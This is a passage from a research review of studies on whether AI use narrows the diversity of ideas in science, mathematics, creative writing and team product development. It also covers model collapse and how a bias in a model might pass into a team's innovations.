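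They instead attribute the narrowing to the supply of data. AI papers clustered in areas where plenty of data already existed, while a topic's earlier impact and funding made little difference. Researchers with a powerful tool for finding patterns have good reason to choose questions with a lot of data. If this explanation is right, AI can change the direction of research even when the software isn't biased toward any topic.

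Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues take this to mean that many scientists were working separately around a few popular results, sometimes on nearly the same thing. But an AI paper and the work that cited it covered a 3.46% wider area than a non-AI paper and the work that cited it, so individual AI papers did not lead to narrower research.

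The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation. The study shows that scientists who use AI are more successful and that their papers cover fewer topics. It does not show how much either would change if a particular scientist started using AI.

### Novel papers and narrow fields

A narrow set of papers can still contain many novel ones. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) scored more than a million papers for creativity, defined as a combination of novelty and citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to be in the top tenth, which is a large difference given that the average chance is 10%.

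They used two measures of novelty: unusual combinations of existing knowledge, and new phrases, which they took as a sign of new concepts. Papers that applied an existing AI model to a problem did best on unusual combinations, while papers whose authors had adapted a model to their own field did best on new phrases. For example, a geologist who runs standard image-recognition software on rock samples brings together two fields that are seldom combined, but may not need new concepts to describe the result.

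These results are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues. If a thousand geologists all used the same software to analyze rock samples, the early papers might be novel, but the thousand papers would be very similar.

Ding and colleagues also report an association, not a causal effect. Their creativity score rises with citations, and Hao and colleagues found that AI papers receive almost twice as many citations a year as other papers. Part of the advantage could therefore come from the popularity of AI. One version of the score uses citations over ten years, but no paper written with ChatGPT is ten years old.

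Ding and colleagues cite research on grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. Proposals prepared with language models were more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research. If the models caused both differences, the grant system would be adding to the narrowing of research by rewarding more conventional proposals. But applicants who choose safer projects may also be more likely to use language models.

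Some narrowing in science began before language models became common. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) measured how far apart the topics were within each article in a sample of 47,959 published between 2010 and 2025. This breadth fell between 2010 and 2022, while the average team grew by about 37%. The paper found no consistent departure from this trend after 2022, and no clear difference in recent changes between subfields that had used a lot of AI and those that had used little.

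Their test cannot rule out a small effect of generative AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, breadth fell by 0.014 between 2010 and 2022. After 2022, it was on average 0.011 below the forecast, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.026 below to 0.004 above. The measure also covers only the topics within each article, so a thousand specialised articles on different subjects would each have little breadth even if together they covered a wide range. Still, anyone comparing papers from before and after ChatGPT's release has to allow for a decline that was already under way.

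### New proofs of old problems

AI's mathematical results in 2026 seem hard to reconcile with the idea that models mostly repeat what is common. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, who writes on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results found with AI. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

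At least one of the new proofs also used an original method, which shows that the model could do more than reuse familiar ones. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems even a slight improvement on the standard approximate solutions would be extremely hard to compute. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026).

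But people had chosen the problems. A conjecture specifies what to prove but not how, so a new proof can show originality in method without showing any in the choice of question. Mathematicians were already discussing the 100 problems on the list, so AI could solve all of them without widening the range of questions in mathematics, unless the solutions led people or models to ask new ones.

OpenAI's earlier results have the same limit. In August 2026, it announced solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. The company set the model to work on them, and humans prepared the manuscripts with its help, according to the statement reproduced by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. The omission doesn't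 make the proofs less original, but it means we can't tell from the ten successes how often the model finds an original method.

Mathematics also suits a model that rarely produces good ideas. As with product ideas, a large enough pool of attempts will probably contain a good one, and a computer can check formal proofs and discard the failures. But no program can reliably identify the best of thousands of AI-generated plots, so a publisher would have to pay people to read them.

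A single original proof is also little evidence of how diverse AI proofs are as a set. To measure that, researchers would need to compare the methods in many AI proofs with those in human proofs of similar problems. djbinder's analysis offers a small clue about direction. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture by giving a case where it fails. In human results over the previous decade, the share was a quarter. By this crude division, AI did not push mathematics strongly towards one kind of result.

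Models did worse on research that involved more judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met, on any task, the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

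Relying on a first attempt resembles the fixation that Deng and colleagues saw in product ideas. Models' poor judgment of their own answers may matter even more. In Epoch's research tasks, no proof checker could determine which findings were important, and a model that overrates its answer may not search for a better one.

This could explain why models found new methods in mathematics but reused old ideas in Epoch's tests. However, the tasks differed in many other ways, and Epoch tested only a small sample of one organisation's work. A direct test would compare the answer a model chooses to submit for an open-ended research task with the one experts choose from hundreds of its attempts. If the experts regularly found original work that the model had passed over, its judgment would be the main obstacle to originality. If all the attempts reused the same ideas, the obstacle would be its range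 of ideas.

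## Does the narrowing build up over time?

Many of the effects measured so far are modest. De Rooij and Biskjaer found that AI made creative work about a third of a standard deviation more alike on average. A modest effect could still grow in three ways. People might imitate work that others made with AI, which would spread AI's influence to people who never use it. Users might keep habits they learned from a model after they stop using it. Developers might train new models on text that earlier models helped to write.

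### Ideas passed from person to person

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) tested the first route with 844 volunteers from 48 countries. Each person saw six creative uses for an object such as a tyre, ranked them, and added one of their own. The new idea became an example for the next people in the chain. Each chain lasted 20 turns, and the researchers planned seven chains for every combination of object and condition.

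All the examples in the control chains came from people. The other chains mixed in ideas from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Low-exposure chains included two AI ideas at a time, and high-exposure chains included more. Only some chains labelled the AI ideas.

High exposure made the pool of ideas more varied. The reported effect sizes imply that a random sample of ideas from the high-exposure chains would be more varied than one from the control chains about 63% to 66% of the time. Low exposure had little or no effect, and labelling made no overall difference. The ideas did not become more original in any condition, even though ChatGPT's ideas scored 0.6 points higher than people's on a five-point scale.

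On a 100-point scale, diversity fell by 0.39 points per turn in the control chains but rose by 0.14 to 0.18 points per turn in the high-exposure chains, a difference of 0.53 to 0.57 points. Over a whole chain, the control group lost about 7 points and the high-exposure groups gained about 3. That gain is small enough to be chance, so it is safer to say that the AI ideas stopped a decline than that they increased diversity.

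Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people who see one another's ideas converge, and that ideas from outside interrupt this convergence. That may be only part of the explanation, because they tracked diversity over time by comparing ideas from the same turn in different chains, and people in one chain never saw the ideas in another. The control chains may have drifted separately towards the same obvious uses.

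Differences in design may explain why this result seems to contradict Doshi and Hauser, whose writers produced more similar stories with AI. Their unaided writers saw nobody else's ideas, so their stories were independent. The control group in the chains was already borrowing from other people, and ChatGPT's ideas gave the other groups one more source. Participants in the chains also could not ask ChatGPT for anything and only saw its ideas mixed with human ones, which Ashkinaze and colleagues call passive exposure. ChatGPT had written those ideas in lists of five, with settings that discourage repetition, so they were probably more varied than answers to many separate requests for one idea. AI can therefore add variety to a group whose members copy one another and reduce it in a group whose members would otherwise work independently. The chain experiment covers only one short task and an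 old model, and ideas pass through a culture for much longer than 20 turns.

Outside the laboratory, the clearest signs of imitation are in speech. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) cites research by Yakura and colleagues on words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. After ChatGPT's release, these words became roughly 25% to 50% more common each year in unscripted conversations and academic talks. If AI caused the increase, the speakers must have adopted the words themselves, since they were not reading out AI text. Morteza Dehghani, a professor at the University of Southern California, says that even people who don't use language models start to write like them (Axios, *AI is changing how we write and speak*, 2026). The speech data fit this claim, but the speakers could equally have learned the words from their own chats with ChatGPT.

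### More people using the same model

Collective diversity can also fall because more people adopt a model, even if its effect on each user stays the same. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) studied this with short stories and with hypotheses about odd events, such as stars disappearing one by one. The researchers collected about 50 texts per prompt for each of several ways of working, then mixed unaided and AI-assisted texts in different proportions to simulate different levels of adoption. The "dynamics" in the title therefore refers to changes with adoption rather than over time.

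If a share x of people use AI, the average difference between two texts is

diversity = (1−x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1−x) × B

H is the average difference between two unaided texts, A between two assisted texts, and B between an unaided text and an assisted one. The table uses invented values, with H set to 100. The repetitive tool has A = 50 and B = 100, and the varied tool has A = 90 and B = 110.

| Share of people using AI | Diversity with repetitive tool | Diversity with varied tool |
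|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 99.5 | 101.7 |
| 50% | 87.5 | 102.5 |
| 100% | 50 | 90 |

With the repetitive tool, the first users barely reduce diversity, because a random pair rarely includes two of them. The loss grows with the square of adoption, so a trial with a tenth of a company's staff would show almost none of the loss expected at full adoption. With the varied tool, diversity is highest at partial adoption, because assisted texts differ more from unaided texts than texts of either kind differ from each other. Nguyen and colleagues found such peaks in several of their curves from real data.

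In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, diversity fell fastest when people copied the model's answer. It held up better when a person wrote the final text. When the model supplied ideas and people did the writing, diversity at full adoption was above the unaided level for hypotheses and slightly below it for stories. When people supplied the ideas and the model did the writing, diversity was lower on both tasks. They compared whole texts, so a model's uniform wording lowers measured diversity even when the ideas come from different people.

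Replacing the single model with a mixture of five models and many personas also raised diversity in most of the arrangements.

Real users choose whether to adopt a tool, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also tested the hypothesis task with GPT-5.4 while letting people accept or refuse help. The table compares the diversity they observed with the result of mixing texts at the same level of adoption, with the diversity of unaided work set to 100.

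| Help offered | Share who accepted | Observed diversity | Diversity from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 84 | 83 |
| A draft to edit | 53% | 94 | 91 |
| Ideas to write from | 67% | 105 | 104 |

The simulation worked well for diversity but overestimated quality by 7 to 10 points.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to predict the diversity curves for ways of working that they had left out of the data. A formula based on adoption and unaided diversity had an average error of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error fell to 0.016 when they added how varied the model's own answers were, how far these were from people's answers, and how strongly the model shaped the finished text. The data still included the same prompts, so the accuracy may not carry over to other tasks, such as product design.

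### After the help ends

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* reports two experiments on the second route. In one, 460 people thought of uses for three objects, with a list of AI ideas, a list of AI strategies or no help. They then played the video game Snake for a minute and worked alone on a new object. In this last round, the ideas of people who had seen strategies were less original and, as described earlier, more alike than those of people who had never had help. People who had seen lists of ideas did not differ significantly from the unaided group in originality, or in how much each person's own ideas varied.

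The difference may come from what people could reuse. A list of uses for a tyre is little help with a bottle, but a strategy such as combining the object with something else works for both.

The other experiment tested performance rather than diversity. It gave 640 people puzzles with one right answer, such as finding the word that links "shelf", "log" and "worm" (it is "book"). People who received the answers from AI did better while they had them. But when people who had received AI hints later worked on their own, their success rate was 10.6 percentage points lower than that of people who had never had AI help (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). In both experiments, the final test followed a break of only a minute, which is too short to show a lasting habit.

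*When ChatGPT is gone* followed 61 students for longer. For five days, 31 of them used ChatGPT for two creative tasks a day, and the other 30 worked alone. The ChatGPT users produced better ideas on those days, but most of their advantage had disappeared by day 7, when everyone worked unaided. The similarity of their ideas lasted longer. About a month after the experiment, when both groups worked without ChatGPT, average similarity had risen from its starting level of 0.35 to 0.39 among the former users and fallen from 0.36 to 0.33 in the other group.

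This is the most direct evidence that homogenization can persist after people stop using the tool, but it is weak. The follow-up had one task, thinking of uses for a sponge. The very small p-value was again calculated as if pairs of answers were independent. Students who had grown used to ChatGPT may also have kept using it during the month. The paper is inconsistent about whether the former users' ideas were more novel at that point. Its text reports no difference, but one of its tables shows a significant one.

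### Models that learn from models

The third route can lead to model collapse, the loss of rare content over several generations of models.

Rare ideas can disappear by chance over repeated rounds of training, even if every model copies its data as faithfully as it can. Suppose the ship narrates 1% of all sea stories. A model learns this share exactly and writes 100 sea stories, and developers train the next model on those stories alone. The chance that the ship narrates none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the next model can never write such a story in this simple example. The chance that the idea has disappeared rises to 53% after two rounds and about 73% after five.

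Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), which *Nature* published in revised form in 2024. They trained a small language model over several rounds, each time on text generated by the previous version, and its output degenerated. It degenerated much less when they kept a tenth of the original human text in every round.

Later researchers questioned whether developers would ever discard their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each model's output to the existing training data instead of replacing that data. The models then stopped getting steadily worse, and the researchers proved that the error stays below a fixed limit for a simple statistical model.

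The sea stories show why. If each batch of new stories joins the pool, the first batch makes up half of the pool when it is added, the second a third, the third a quarter, and so on. The random error (variance) that a batch adds is proportional to the square of its share. The total is proportional to 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which stays below 0.65 however many batches are added. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds nearly 1 on the same scale.

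This protection works against random error, but assistants also systematically favour common answers. Suppose each model uses the ship as narrator only half as often as the stories in its training data do. The table shows how common such stories would be in the training data after nine rounds if chance played no part.

| What developers do with the new stories | Share narrated by the ship |
|---|---|
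| Replace the old stories with them | 0.002% |
| Add them to all earlier stories | 0.35% |
| Train on half new model stories and half fresh human stories | 0.67% |

Simply keeping the old data slows the decline but doesn't stop it. With a steady supply of fresh human stories, the share settles at two-thirds of its original level. But this assumes that models don't influence the human writers. If writers have begun to imitate models, or use them to write, their stories no longer restore the full 1%. Developers can also filter the training data, so real models may not follow any row of the table.

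Narrowing can build up without any training. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes a study in which AI systems repeatedly turned images into text and the text back into images. Diversity collapsed because only some kinds of meaning survived each conversion. A person editing the text between conversions could have put something unusual back in.

### People who avoid sounding like AI

Some researchers expect culture to resist this narrowing. In *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI is making culture and thought more alike), Liu (2026) cites Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento. Acerbi points out that new small-scale cultures keep appearing even though globalisation has reduced the number of languages. Liu adds that people want to be distinctive, especially when they fear that readers will mistake their writing for a machine's.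 Competition can strengthen this wish, since unusual work may pay better in a crowded market.

In a survey by the company Use.AI, 39% of respondents said they change how they write to avoid sounding like AI, according to TechRadar's *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI*. There is also some evidence of this in published writing. Mezeklieva cites studies of the word "delve", whose use in major scholarly databases rose by more than 1,500% between 2022 and 2024. Its use fell after researchers and online communities identified it as a sign of ChatGPT. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which attracted less attention, kept spreading.

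Mezeklieva then tested whether people could keep up this avoidance. Participants took turns editing a news article to make it seem more human than the work of a simulated model, which already used the previous participants' tricks. By their own judgement, they found new ways to do so in every round. But the vocabulary of the articles became steadily less varied, because people tended to simplify the text. People who try to differ from a machine will therefore not necessarily write more varied text. The experiment measured the variety of words within each article, so it does not show whether the articles became more alike.

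People also have to recognise that something is common before they can avoid it. Readers learned to spot "delve" because they saw it repeatedly, but someone who names a toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle" never sees that eight other people chose the same name.

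## What happens to a team's ideas when it works with a model?

A team can protect the variety of its ideas in ways that a person working alone can't. Its members know different things, they can object to one another's suggestions, and they usually discard most of their ideas before submitting one. Dong and Yakura describe collective diversity as the link between a varied group of people and the better work companies hope to get from them.

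A model can narrow a team's ideas before discussion, if the members all take their ideas from it, or at selection, if the pool is varied but teams tend to choose the model's suggestions. Suppose ten teams each have nine ideas that no other team has, plus an app idea that a model suggested to all of them. Two ideas drawn at random from different teams' pools would match only 1% of the time, but if every team picks the app, all ten final proposals are the same. The pools would show almost no homogenization, so a study would have to compare them with the final proposals to see that the narrowing happened at selection.

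### A product workshop at Procter & Gamble

For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) ran a one-day online workshop at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble and analysed the work of 791 employees, 776 of whom also completed every survey. Participants worked on real needs of their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. They wrote five ideas, chose one and developed it into a full proposal.

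The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4 in most sessions and GPT-4o in the last ones. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing how people had worked.

| Way of working | Quality, in standard deviations above people alone without AI | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
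|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The benefit of AI to people who already had a colleague is less clear. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.24). Pairs with AI also had a clearly larger share of top proposals than people working alone without AI, but their lead over pairs without AI could again be due to chance (p = 0.19).

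The experts also rated how technical each proposal was, from 1 to 7. Among people working alone without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-focused ones, but this difference disappeared among those who used AI.

With AI, the pairs' proposals also formed a single group, whereas without it they tended to cluster at the technical or the commercial end, perhaps because one member's view prevailed. The evidence for two clusters is weak, however. Dell'Acqua and colleagues calculated a bimodality coefficient of 0.564 without AI and 0.482 with it. The usual threshold for two clusters is about 0.555, the score for a perfectly even spread, so the unaided pairs were barely above it. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe the unaided pairs' proposals as balanced.

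### Broader people or fewer specialists?

The difference between the professions could have faded for either of two reasons. AI may have helped each person consider a wider range of solutions, so that chemists could propose marketing ideas and marketers could propose new materials. Or it may have moved everyone towards the same mixture of technical and commercial ideas, so that the company lost the proposals only a specialist would have made.

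The average for each profession cannot distinguish these explanations, but the spread of all the proposals can. With equal numbers from each profession,

total variance = average variance within the professions + variance between their averages

Here is an example with invented technicality scores.

| | Commercial average | Research average | Variance within professions | Variance between averages | Total variance |
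|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| With AI, broader range | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| With AI, lost specialisation | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both AI rows, a person's profession no longer predicts which kind of proposal they will write. In the first row, the company still receives proposals as varied as before. In the second, the proposals have half the variance they had before.

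Dell'Acqua and colleagues favour the broader-range explanation and say that AI preserved the range of technical depth among the pairs' proposals. But each person or pair developed only one proposal, so these scores cannot show that any individual's range grew. Scoring each person's five initial ideas would test that directly.

Technicality is also only one dimension of a proposal. Two razor proposals could both score 4 and describe the same razor or completely different ones. A fuller test would compare the content of all the proposals written for the same business need, with and without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues mention a comparison of this general kind in an endnote. They found that the AI-assisted proposals were more similar to one another in embedding space, but they don't give a figure.

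That is evidence of homogenization in real product development, but some of the similarity may be in the writing. AI-assisted proposals were more than twice as long as unaided ones, and many participants took over three-quarters of their sentences from the assistant. Rewriting every proposal in the same style and length, much as Terwiesch and colleagues did with students' product ideas, would show how much of the similarity is in the products.

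In their main discussion of homogenization, Dell'Acqua and colleagues point instead to the range of quality. The gap between a participant's best and worst ideas was about the same with and without AI. This doesn't settle whether AI makes teams' ideas more alike, because every team could submit the same five ideas without narrowing that gap.

### Choosing the best of five

In the workshop, pairs without AI chose the best of their five ideas about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs who used AI. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. AI users still ended up with better ideas to develop, because their five were better on average.

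Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to judge ideas they did not fully work out themselves. This fits their survey better than another of their suggestions, that the assistant may have flattered users and made them too confident in their first ideas. AI users were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect a place in the top tenth, which gives some reason to doubt the flattery explanation.

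These figures measure quality, so they do not show whether AI users chose more familiar ideas. Fixing the number of ideas at five also removed one of AI's main advantages, its ability to supply many more.

### The same assistant before or after selection

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, let the number of ideas vary and followed them from the pool to the final text. They put 444 students at a Chinese university into 148 teams of three. Each team had to combine two everyday objects, such as a refrigerator and a calendar, into one or more new products. The software enforced three stages:

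1. **Search (15 minutes):** think of as many concepts as possible without making final decisions.
2. **Selection (15 minutes):** choose the best ideas and develop them.
3. **Review (10 minutes):** check the proposals and submit them.

The researchers randomly varied when teams could use DeepSeek V3.2, a language model from China. Some teams had it only during search, some only during selection, some throughout and some never. A fifth group had it during search, with a warning under every answer that the output might be inaccurate or incomplete. Members talked in a team chat, but each saw the model's answers privately.

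Huang and colleagues counted the distinct ideas in members' notes at the end of the search stage, then looked for matching text in the submission. Four experts rated the proposals without knowing which teams had used AI.

| AI available | Ideas in the pool after search | Pool ideas that reached the submission | Submitted text traceable to the search stage | Proposals submitted | Average creativity rating |
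|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 19.8 | 5.1 | 71% | 2.9 | 4.88 |
| Search only, with warning | 13.6 | 3.7 | 51% | 2.2 | 4.71 |
| Throughout | 12.5 | 2.7 | 32% | 2.5 | 4.87 |
| Selection only | 3.8 | 0.4 | 5% | 3.6 | 4.52 |
| Never | 3.9 | 1.2 | 22% | 2.1 | 4.39 |

Early access to AI raised the ratings by 0.49 points compared with no AI. Late access raised them by 0.13 points, which could be due to chance. The difference between early and late access was 0.36 points (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.65).

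Huang and colleagues attribute the early gain mainly to having a larger pool to choose from. If ideas vary independently in quality, the best two of four average 0.66 standard deviations above the mean, and the best two of 20 average 1.64. The researchers calculate that, with a realistic spread of ratings, the larger pool would add 0.46 points, close to the 0.49 they observed.

But the assistant supplied 18.6 of the 19.8 ideas in the average early-access pool, and ideas from one model may not be independent. If their qualities had a correlation of 0.5, the 1.64 in the formula from the beginning of this report would fall to 1.16, and the larger pool would add only about half as much. The count of 19.8 may also be too high, because the researchers removed duplicates by comparing wording, which can miss duplicates that are worded differently. Ideas that were better on average, as at Procter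 & Gamble, could explain the rest of the gain.

The assistant also replaced some of the teams' own thinking, at least as measured by their notes. In teams with early access, members' notes contained 1.3 ideas of their own, compared with 3.9 in teams without AI.

### Why late access led to more searching

Teams that first received the assistant during selection had the same small pools of ideas as teams without AI. They then kept 11% of those ideas, compared with 32% in teams without AI, and used 29% of their requests to ask for new ones. Teams with access throughout used 11% of their requests for new ideas during the same 15 minutes. Both groups with AI had the same assistant and hidden instructions, so the difference comes from whether they could use it earlier.

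Huang and colleagues explain this with a model of how a team spends its remaining time. Adding an idea of average quality μ to K proposals with average quality Q changes the average by

(μ − Q) / (K + 1)

Suppose an average idea is worth 4. Adding one would lower a team's average by 0.33 if its two existing proposals average 5, but by only 0.1 if they average 4.3. The team with the lower average has more reason to keep searching, especially if it expects some credit for quantity. These teams did expect it, because the researchers had told them that the number of proposals would count a little.

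Comparing a new idea with existing ones also takes time the team could spend on development. In a numerical example, the researchers found that a team should make the comparison only when about half of the selection stage remains. After that, the team does better to keep the new idea without checking it. This would explain why late-access teams submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, with no clear gain in average quality.

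Teams with late access put 9.6% of the separate ideas in the assistant's answers into their submissions without those ideas ever appearing in the team chat, compared with 3.9% for teams with early access. Skipping discussion cannot by itself explain the late-access teams' lower ratings, because teams with access throughout did it just as often during selection (11.3%) and their work scored almost as high as that of early-access teams.

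The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of timing, because the assistant's instructions also differed between early and late access. The instructions were to offer as many ideas as possible during search and to help refine them during selection.

Late access also looks better when a company will keep only one idea. It raised the rating of a team's best proposal by 0.43 points over no AI, and early access raised it by only 0.22 points more (p = 0.055). The effect of timing also depends on who rates the proposals. The four experts agreed only modestly, and ratings from a panel of ten language models showed no difference between early and late access, so a company that relied on such ratings would have concluded that timing did not matter.

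Despite its detailed records, the experiment provides limited evidence about diversity. Teams with early or late access to AI used slightly more varied wording within each submission than teams without AI. Late-access submissions were no more similar to other teams' work than early-access ones were. Neither result shows whether submissions from teams with AI resembled one another more than those from teams without it, which is a real possibility when one model supplies most of the ideas.

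The warning reduced the share of sentences that closely matched the assistant's output from 65% to 47%, with no clear change in quality. It may also have made different teams' work more varied, but a smaller share of AI text does not establish that.

### One shared assistant or one each?

Personal assistants let team members bring different suggestions to a discussion, but they also let members skip the discussion. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) compared shared and personal assistants for people writing code in pairs. Pairs accepted 67% of the shared assistant's contributions and 45% of those from personal assistants. The pairs also found the shared assistant less disruptive, because personal ones divided their attention.

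In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups of three strangers likewise preferred a model that worked with the whole group. Their tasks had correct answers, so a group could succeed by agreeing on the right one. A team inventing a product may agree just as easily on an ordinary idea.

Neither result shows which arrangement gives a team more varied ideas. In the earlier example of a narrowed model, three ideas had probabilities of 78%, 17% and 5%. If three members each privately ask that model for one idea, they will get about 1.6 different ideas on average. If they instead ask for three different ideas in a shared session, they could get all three. Private sessions could do better if each member writes a request based on their own expertise, since each request would give the model different information. But neither arrangement prevents overlap between teams if every team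 makes the same request.

In *Group-AI collaboration enhances creativity performance*, 96 students each worked in a group with AI, alone with AI and in a group without it. The groups with AI produced the most useful and original work. In the Procter & Gamble study, by contrast, adding a colleague to a person with AI barely changed average quality. But higher ratings for each group's work do not show that different groups had different ideas.

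### A model in place of a colleague

Some companies may use a model to replace a team member. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) compared ads made by two people with ads made by a person and an AI agent that used GPT-4o. They ran the ads on X for 20 days, and the ads appeared about 4.9 million times and received 7,546 clicks. Overall, the two kinds of team made ads that performed similarly, and ads with better text drew more clicks.

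These results do not show how similar the ads were to one another. A follow-up on the same experimental platform, *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), collected 7,266 ads from 1,258 people working with AI agents. A collection that large could be used to study similarity between teams, if the study compared ads for the same brief and included a matching set from human pairs.

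*Creative or Uncreative Partner* compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with GPT-4o. Participants came up with unusual uses for objects and wrote short stories. The apparent advantage of working with AI came mainly from its longer answers. Ideas from people with AI were no more original or diverse than those from human pairs, and people's own contributions were less creative when their partner was a model. These results don't show whether different pairs' ideas became more alike.

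These results need not conflict with Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI ideas improved people's stories. Their unaided writers worked alone, while the people in this experiment had a human partner. AI may help people who would otherwise work alone without helping them more than a human partner would. At Procter & Gamble, too, AI clearly helped people working alone, but a person with AI did not clearly outperform two people.

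PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* reports another experiment, which compared human pairs with people using ChatGPT or Google. The human pairs were better at producing ideas that branched in many directions.

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) compares human teams with teams made up entirely of AI agents that discuss ideas among themselves, so its title does not conflict with the findings above about people working with a model. Larger teams were less creative, whether they consisted of people or agents. Some forms of discussion made the agents' ideas more novel but less useful.

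### Variety within a team and between teams

Gindert and Müller (2024), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Ideation*, compared three-person teams with and without a tool based on GPT-4 Turbo. They report that teams with AI produced better and more diverse ideas in less time. AI can make each team's ideas more varied while making different teams' ideas more alike, so this finding and the greater similarity among AI-assisted proposals at Procter & Gamble can both be true.

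Suppose two teams each propose three products for students. Without AI, one team proposes three study aids and the other proposes three kitchen gadgets. With AI, each proposes a study aid, a kitchen gadget and an app.

| | Two ideas from the same team differ in kind | Two ideas from different teams differ in kind |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0% | 100% |
| With AI | 100% | 67% |

Each team would reasonably feel that AI had broadened its thinking, but a company that hired two teams to get different approaches would see more overlap between their ideas.

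To detect this, researchers have to calculate similarity separately for ideas from the same team and ideas from different teams, both before and after selection. The endnote by Dell'Acqua and colleagues is the most direct evidence here on similarity between different teams' finished work, but it does not show whether the initial ideas already overlapped. Huang and colleagues could check this in their own data, because they logged the notes and submissions of 119 teams with some access to AI and 29 without it, all working on the same three product tasks.

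## How could biased training data be traced into a team's innovations?

Suppose a model was trained on far more pitches for apps than for physical products, and a team that uses it launches an app. Anyone who attributes that choice to the training data has to show that the bias passed through every step between training and launch.

| Link | What researchers would have to show | Closest evidence |
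|---|---|---|
| Training data to model | A model trained on more app pitches proposes more apps | Skobelev and colleagues made models' answers more or less varied by training them on human ones |
| Model to suggestions | The lean survives the prompts that teams actually write | Deng and colleagues widened GPT-4o's range of ideas with personas |
| Suggestions to drafts | Teams with the model write up more apps | Jakesch and colleagues planted opinions in a writing assistant |
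| Drafts to selected ideas | The extra apps survive when teams choose | Huang and colleagues followed ideas from teams' notes to their submissions |
| Selected ideas to outcome | More teams launch, patent or publish something digital | No experiment with randomly assigned models |

Each study covers one link or two. As of December 2026, no published study appears to join them all.

Multiplying the results of separate studies would not fill the gap, because the teams that pass a bias along at one stage may block it at the next. For example, half of all teams might include the model's suggested apps in their drafts but always drop them before launch, while the other half ignore the model but launch whatever they draft. Suggestions would reach drafts half the time and drafts would reach the market half the time, so multiplication would predict that a quarter of suggestions become products, when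 in fact none do. Researchers can discover this only by following the same teams from suggestion to launch.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to connecting the steps in this chain, and it covers the middle ones. In the study, 123 students in Bangladesh wrote career plans for people described in short biographies. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the person's name and pronouns. Some students worked without AI, some with a neutral version of the open-weight model Llama 3.3, and some with a version that had hidden instructions to favour stereotypically male jobs for men and stereotypically female jobs for women.

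The researchers first had both versions of the model write plans on their own. They scored each plan by the share of its sentences that described the person as independent or goal-directed. The gap between the scores for men and women was 0.019 in the neutral model's own plans and 0.343 in the biased model's. In the students' plans, it was 0.032 with the neutral model and 0.242 with the biased one. The instructions widened the model's gap by 0.324 and the students' gap by 0.210, so about 65% of the bias reached the students' work. That percentage is very uncertain because there were only about 20 plans for each combination of model and gender.

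Hossain and colleagues introduced the bias through a prompt, so their experiment doesn't test the effects of biased training data. The experiment also ended after one session, with one essay per student, and nobody had to choose among ideas or build anything.

### What earlier research agendas asked for

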